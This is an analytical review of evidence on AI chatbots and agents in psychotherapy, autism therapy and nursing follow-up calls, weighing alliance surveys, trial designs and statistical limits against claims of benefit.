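Many chatbot users report a relationship with the software. Critics who think software can't provide one have to explain this. Woebot Health surveyed about 36,000 people who used its chatbot between November 2019 and August 2020. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) compared the users' answers to a standard questionnaire on the therapeutic alliance with published scores for human therapy, and gave their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports that chatbot users average about 3.36 out of 5 overall and 3.80 for the bond, close to the scores of patients who get CBT from a person. Therabot's users averaged 3.59.

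These scores come from people who stayed long enough to answer. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports an average score of 3.64 among 1,205 users of another CBT chatbot, surveyed within five days of installation. Three days later, only 226 answered again. If four-fifths of the original group had rated the alliance at 3.5 and one-fifth at 4.2, the average would also have been 3.64. If only the second group had then stayed, the average would have risen to 4.2 without anyone changing their rating.

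The same score may also mean different things for a person and a program. On the questionnaire, clients rate, for instance, whether the therapist likes and respects them. Someone who gives Woebot a 4 on that item might believe that Woebot does, or might just mean that its messages are friendly.

A bond matters for treatment only if it helps. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a trial with 995 distressed Israeli students, who got 12 weeks of the chatbot Kai, in-person group therapy, or a waiting list. According to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*, Kai mixes CBT with several related methods and has a human support team on call day and night. Anxiety scores fell 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and 2.17 points more than in group therapy. Group therapy therefore did no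 better than waiting, at least for anxiety, so Kai's advantage over it is not impressive. Anat Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to HCPLive.

Among Kai's users, a stronger alliance was associated with more use (a coefficient of 0.31) and fewer symptoms (−0.58). The second figure means that someone whose alliance rating was one standard deviation above average had symptoms about 0.58 standard deviations lower, with the other variables in the model held constant. In human therapy, the correlation is about half as strong. It seems unlikely that people benefit twice as much from a bond with a chatbot, which suggests that something else is inflating the figure.

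As in human therapy, one possible explanation for the link between alliance and improvement is that people who are already improving rate their helper more favorably. Shoshani and colleagues used structural equation modeling, in which researchers choose the direction of each cause and effect and then fit the resulting model to the data. A model in which improvement strengthens the alliance can often fit the same correlations equally well.

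Researchers could randomize the alliance almost directly with software, unlike with human therapists. They could give two groups the same exercises through a chatbot that remembers names and past troubles for one group but starts afresh each day for the other. The Afghan experiment came close to this. Women rated the supportive listener's emotional responses much higher than plain GPT-4's, and their symptoms improved more with it. But the supportive listener's instructions changed what it said as well as how warmly it said it, so the better relationship may not have caused the improvement.

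### One therapist for every user

The human therapists in a trial differ, and their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. A chatbot is more like a single therapist copied for every user, so it is harder to learn how structure affects results by comparing two chatbots, however many people use them.

Differences between human therapists account for about 5% of the variation in patients' outcomes, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.05, or 0.22. Suppose chatbots differ from one another by as much, for reasons unrelated to structure, such as tone or the quality of the underlying model. If researchers compare one structured chatbot with one unstructured chatbot, the gap between the two will have a standard deviation of

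0.22 × √2 ≈ 0.32,

even if structure makes no difference at all. A million users would not reduce it, because they would all be seeing the same two "therapists". With ten chatbots of each kind, it would shrink to about 0.10. Nobody knows how much chatbots really vary, but the problem applies to the comparison between ChatMind and ChatGPT. Elahimanesh and colleagues avoided part of it by building all three versions on the same model, as did Sahab and colleagues.

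Because an app gives every user the same program, a fault in it can also hurt far more people than the same fault in one counselor. Suppose a counselor tends to change the subject when clients talk about a death. She might see 50 people a year, a few of them bereaved, and a bereaved client could find someone else. If an app with a million users does the same thing and 2% of its users are grieving, 20,000 people will run into the problem, and some will decide that talking about the death is a bad idea.

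If the fault leaves bereaved users half a standard deviation worse off and they make up 2% of users, the average for all users falls by 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 standard deviations, which no trial of a realistic size could detect. Developers would have to look at bereaved users separately, which they can't do with data from trials that exclude them, as REEACT did.

A company can correct such a fault for all users at once, which no supervisor of human therapists can do, but it can also introduce one just as widely. In Kuta's trial, ChatGPT's free version automatically switched people who reached their message limit to a smaller model, so some of them changed models in the middle of treatment, perhaps without noticing.

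## Whether the same pattern appears in autism care and nursing

In psychotherapy, CBT is both easy to automate and the most thoroughly tested, so it is hard to tell which reason led developers to choose it. The two reasons are easier to separate in autism care, because the method that is easiest to write down doesn't have the best results in randomized trials. In nursing, much of the recent work automates routine phone calls, and critics would ask what a nurse might have noticed that the software doesn't detect.

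### Two ways to teach an autistic child

Suppose that Maya, an autistic four-year-old, is learning colors through discrete trial training. A therapist sits across a table from her with a red cup and a blue one. Every trial has the same steps:

1. the therapist gives an instruction ("Touch red");
2. Maya responds, with help if she needs it;
3. the therapist rewards a correct response, perhaps with a sticker, or corrects a wrong one;
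4. the therapist writes down the result, pauses and starts again.

Discrete trial training is part of applied behavior analysis (ABA), a family of methods that teach skills through prompts and rewards. A record of 20 trials might show 16 correct responses, or 80%.

Naturalistic approaches teach skills during play. If Maya reaches for a toy car, her father might wait to hand it over until she looks at him or says "car". *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* (Penner, Zwaigenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these approaches as a mix of behavioral teaching and child-led routines, usually carried out by parents with a therapist's coaching. Purely developmental approaches also follow the child's lead. Nobody can schedule when Maya will want the car, so this kind of teaching is harder to script and to count.

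### What robots and language models teach

Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, found 40 studies of robots for autistic children, 17 of them randomized trials. Mishra, Welch and Popa (2024), in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism*, report that these robots have generally spoken from prewritten scripts. They replaced the script with text from two early language models but kept a structure much like a discrete trial. Their robot describes a social situation, asks a question about it, offers answers to choose from if the child needs help, and praises a correct answer. They tested it with a researcher playing the child while experts watched.

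Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance*, automated ABA more literally. On each turn, their language-model therapist chooses one of six moves: instruction, full help, partial help, reward, pause or "other". It must pause after an instruction so that instructions don't pile up, and a separate check deletes any words that belong to a different move.

They compared how often the model and human therapists used each move with a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, commonly written as

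D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where *pᵢ* is the share of move *i* among the therapists and *qᵢ* its share in the model. Identical shares give zero. In simulated sessions, the system scored 0.083, compared with 0.259 when plain GPT-4o played the therapist. But the measure ignores timing, so a model that praised children as often as therapists do, and always at the wrong moment, would still get a perfect score.

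Lai and colleagues gave the model real dialogues and had it choose the therapist's next move. Its choice matched the therapist's nearly 80% of the time. They call this test "clinical intervention effect", but it measures how well the model imitates therapists and can't show whether a child learned anything.

Other projects are less strictly behavioral. In Kostrubiec and Kruck's *Collaborative Research Project* (2020), a robot helped teach 20 children to ask for things and take turns. The lessons combined ABA with the Pivotal Training Method, which appears to be another name for pivotal response training, a method most specialists class as naturalistic. *Designing LLM-simulated Immersive Spaces to Enhance Autistic Children's Social Affordances Understanding* (2025) describes a system that generates open-ended social situations for children to practice in. A check of 100 simulated responses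 found errors in six, such as a character whose behavior didn't match its intentions.

These projects tend to use behavioral teaching, but four projects are too few to show how strong the tendency is. Measuring it would require counting robots and apps by teaching method, as has been done for chatbot studies in psychotherapy.

### What the trials found

Project AIM, a series of meta-analyses by Sandbank and colleagues, is the most careful summary of the evidence on young autistic children. In the first, from 2020, behavioral interventions had significant benefits when studies of all kinds were included, but not when the analysis was limited to randomized trials. Developmental and naturalistic interventions had benefits in both. The 2023 update added newer trials. Its results for social communication, as Penner and colleagues report them, were:

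| Approach | Randomized trials | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 9 | 0.54 (−0.24 to 1.32) |
| Naturalistic | 32 | 0.35 (0.23 to 0.47) |
| Developmental | 14 | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.44) |
| Technology-based, including robots | 17 | 0.33 (0.02 to 0.64) |

The behavioral estimate is the highest, but its interval runs from a modest harm to a very large benefit. The table therefore shows that the effect of behavioral teaching on social communication is poorly measured, not that the teaching fails. The update did find that behavioral teaching improved emotional and behavioral difficulties, by 0.58 across ten trials.

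Small trials are a longstanding problem. An older review, *Behavioural and Developmental Interventions for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, lists randomized trials of discrete trial training with between two and five children in each group. A trial with three children per group can reliably detect only a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. Several of these trials also compared one version of the training with another, so they couldn't have shown whether the training works better than other approaches.

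The effect of robots and other technology on social communication fell to 0.20, and was no longer clearly above zero, when the researchers excluded ratings by parents and teachers, who usually know which children got the treatment. Developmental and naturalistic interventions still showed a benefit. When the researchers also excluded trials at high risk of biased assessment, the only significant result left was that naturalistic interventions reduced autistic features.

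Even that result is uncertain. *The Effects of the Early Start Denver Model for Children with Autism* (Fuller, Oliver and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 studies of one of the best-known naturalistic programs, covering 640 children. It found gains in cognition and language, each with an effect size of about 0.41, but no significant effect on autism symptoms or social communication. One of the researchers, Sally Rogers, helped create the program, so a bias against it is unlikely.

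A developer guided only by randomized trials would have more reason to build a naturalistic program than a discrete-trial robot. Evidence therefore explains the pattern less well here than it does for CBT chatbots, although reputation may play the same part. Lai and colleagues call ABA the "gold standard" but acknowledge that effects vary and that study design sometimes limits the evidence.

Naturalistic methods usually need a parent, which also gives developers a practical reason to avoid them, but software could coach the parent instead of replacing one. In India and Pakistan, community health workers without specialist training have coached parents in a program called PASS, using structured feedback on videos of the parent and child. If non-specialists can be taught this coaching in a structured way, developers could presumably build some of it into an app.

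Payment rules may have the opposite effect. Penner and colleagues write that funding often favors prescriptive approaches and counts hours of therapy. Yet in a Project AIM analysis of 144 studies with 9,038 children, more hours were not associated with larger effects. Another recent meta-analysis found that intensity and duration mattered, so it remains unclear whether more therapy works better.

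### Objections from autistic people

Many autistic adults object to the goals of behavioral therapy as well as its methods. They say that therapists rewarded them for making eye contact, keeping their hands still and doing as they were told, and that this taught them to hide distress. Some early programs in applied behavior analysis (ABA) also punished children, including by slapping them. In 2018, Henny Kupferstein, an autistic researcher, published a survey in which nearly half of the respondents who had been through ABA reported symptoms that suggested PTSD.

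Justin Leaf and other behavior analysts replied that the survey's methods, including leading questions, were too weak to support its conclusions. A survey of volunteers can't show that ABA caused the symptoms, but trials that never looked for harm aren't grounds for dismissing it. Penner and colleagues say research must pay more attention to adverse events.

Practitioners also argue that ABA has changed and that therapists now fit its goals to the child. *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autistic Children* makes this case, citing gains in language, daily living skills and intellectual functioning. It also lists reducing "inappropriate behaviors" as an aim, and much of the dispute is about who decides which behaviors count as inappropriate.

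Automation makes this dispute more pressing. A robot with a camera could count how often Maya looks at its face, and it would log a score of 18 out of 20 as a success whether she enjoyed the lesson or endured it. The objection also applies to naturalistic programs, because their best-supported result is a reduction in autistic features, which many autistic people don't accept as a goal.

Outside measures, such as employment and independent living, can also differ widely from how people rate their own lives. In a British study that followed autistic children to age 23, only 5% lived independently and 36% had ordinary paid jobs. Yet they rated their quality of life about as highly as other people in the UK did, except for their social relationships.

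Autism care probably shows the same pattern as psychotherapy, but with weaker trial evidence for the method developers favor. It is unknown whether children do worse because of it. To find out, researchers could compare a robot that runs discrete trials with an app that coaches parents during play, and let autistic adults help choose which outcomes to measure.

### Phone calls before and after procedures

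Suppose Peter needs a cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya might phone him the day before. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* reports that Sofiya tells patients when to arrive, where to park and what to eat, asks about allergies and medications, and answers questions or passes them to a nurse. The study's main outcome was the share of calls completed, though the researchers also surveyed patients' satisfaction. If Peter said he was frightened because his brother had died of heart disease, the call could count as complete even if no one responded to his fear.

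El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, report that the agent made 1,606 calls over the whole project. A registered nurse had to review every call, and the agent was not allowed to give medication advice. In the second phase, 3% of 800 calls had a reliability problem. The researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with the 20 minutes that nurses said a normal call took. That would save about 300 hours in total, but the researchers based the estimate on when nurses signed reports, and the study had no comparison group.

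El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI in nursing and related work. Only four tested a system with patients in ordinary care or something close to it. In those four, the AI received patients, collected information or prepared documents, while nurses and doctors still made the clinical decisions. The reviewers found no evidence of lasting benefit to patients or of less nursing work overall.

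Developers of follow-up systems have trouble scoring them. In *FollowUpBot*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that questions patients after surgery, and scored it on coverage, satisfaction and the accuracy of its reports. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) points out that there is no standard test, because medication questions, symptom reports and appointment requests need different kinds of answer. The researchers had a language model score answers to 400 real patient questions, and physicians assessed 85 cases without knowing where the answers came from.

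### Comfort, trust and missed concerns

Some studies measure how patients feel, and their results don't support the idea that automation always makes care colder. In one of the four live studies, 2,164 outpatients dealt with either a nurse at reception or an audio chatbot backed by a nurse. Researchers recorded negative emotions in 2.4% of the chatbot group and 7.8% of the nurse group, and the chatbot group was more satisfied. The system was supposed to alert the nurse when it was unsure, but it missed 6 of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful replies. The analysis also doesn't seem to account for which nurse was on duty, so the differences may be less certain than they look.

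A randomized trial directly measured anxiety in men awaiting prostate cancer surgery. An exploratory analysis suggested that answers from an AI could ease patients' anxiety even without a doctor's involvement, according to The ASCO Post. In *Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, average satisfaction was about the same with and without AI, but ratings varied more in the AI group, which included some dissatisfied patients.

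The best evidence on missed concerns comes from Dora, a system that phones people after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, reduced vision, flashing lights and floaters. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, compared it with clinicians' own calls to the same patients a week after surgery:

| | Clinician had a concern | Clinician had no concern |
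|---|---|---|
| Dora had a concern | 1 | 50 |
| Dora had no concern | 0 | 36 |

Dora's sensitivity, the share of real concerns it caught, was 100%, but only one of the 87 patients had a real concern, so the 95% interval runs from 21% to 100%. At this rate, a study would need about 4,350 calls to include 50 patients with a real concern. Dora also sent 51 patients to a clinician for review, so it could have spared clinicians at most 36 calls. An earlier study cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* found a sensitivity of 94% and far fewer false alarms.

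Four weeks after surgery, Dora missed four patients whose treatment had to change. Three had no symptoms, and doctors found the problem only by examining the eye, so a nurse on the phone would have missed them too. The fourth had double vision, which isn't one of the five symptoms on Dora's list. Two other errors, in the first week, are more worrying because a nurse might have avoided them by asking the patients what they meant. Both patients mentioned floaters, but when Dora failed to register the answer and asked again, they said they had none.

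Hardly any of these studies can show whether patients end up healthier. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a trial of automated calls that followed a decision tree. Patients rated 88% of the contacts they completed as useful, but their quality of life was only 2.1 points higher than with usual care on a 100-point scale (interval −7.8 to 12.0). The researchers planned to recruit 385 patients but had recruited 103 when the sale of their technology supplier cut the trial short.

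### The case for checklists

The case for protocols is stronger in nursing than in talk therapy, because forgetting one item can kill someone. A warm conversation won't make up for failing to ask a patient about blood thinners. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a safety checklist. The study compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported no significant drop in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals after checklists became mandatory. A checklist probably helps only if staff use it properly, and a completed form doesn't prove that they did.

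Checklists can also support the personal side of care. *Humanising care in adult intensive care units through patient identity tools* describes a hospital where staff had filled in only 23% of the "get to know me" boards, which describe patients as people. Reminders and checklist prompts raised that share. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026) played a Dora call to seven Turkish speakers in London, who asked for warmth, a chance to interact and access to a clinician for complicated problems. The researchers turned these requests into a ten-point checklist for a good call that includes empathy.

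Software can also keep track of a checklist while a nurse talks to the patient. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a trial that supports calling patients after they leave the hospital, suggests that AI could prompt nurses during the call so that they don't forget a question. The prompts might free nurses to listen better, or nurses might just read them aloud.

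Nursing fits the first part of the critics' claim, since developers automate calls with fixed content and often score them by which tasks were completed. The reason is less suspicious than in psychotherapy, because hospitals deliberately keep clinical judgment for nurses and doctors. Automating the call about parking and allergies also doesn't stop a nurse from comforting Peter, whereas a CBT app may be the only treatment he gets. Any harm would come from losing a conversation in which patients mention things nobody thought to ask about.

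Researchers could measure that loss by randomly assigning patients to a call from a nurse or from an AI agent. The next day, a second nurse who didn't know which call each patient had received would phone everyone and ask what was worrying them. If 5% of patients had a serious concern outside the script, and nurses had picked up 80% of these concerns and the AI 60%, a trial with about 1,600 patients in each group would probably detect the difference.
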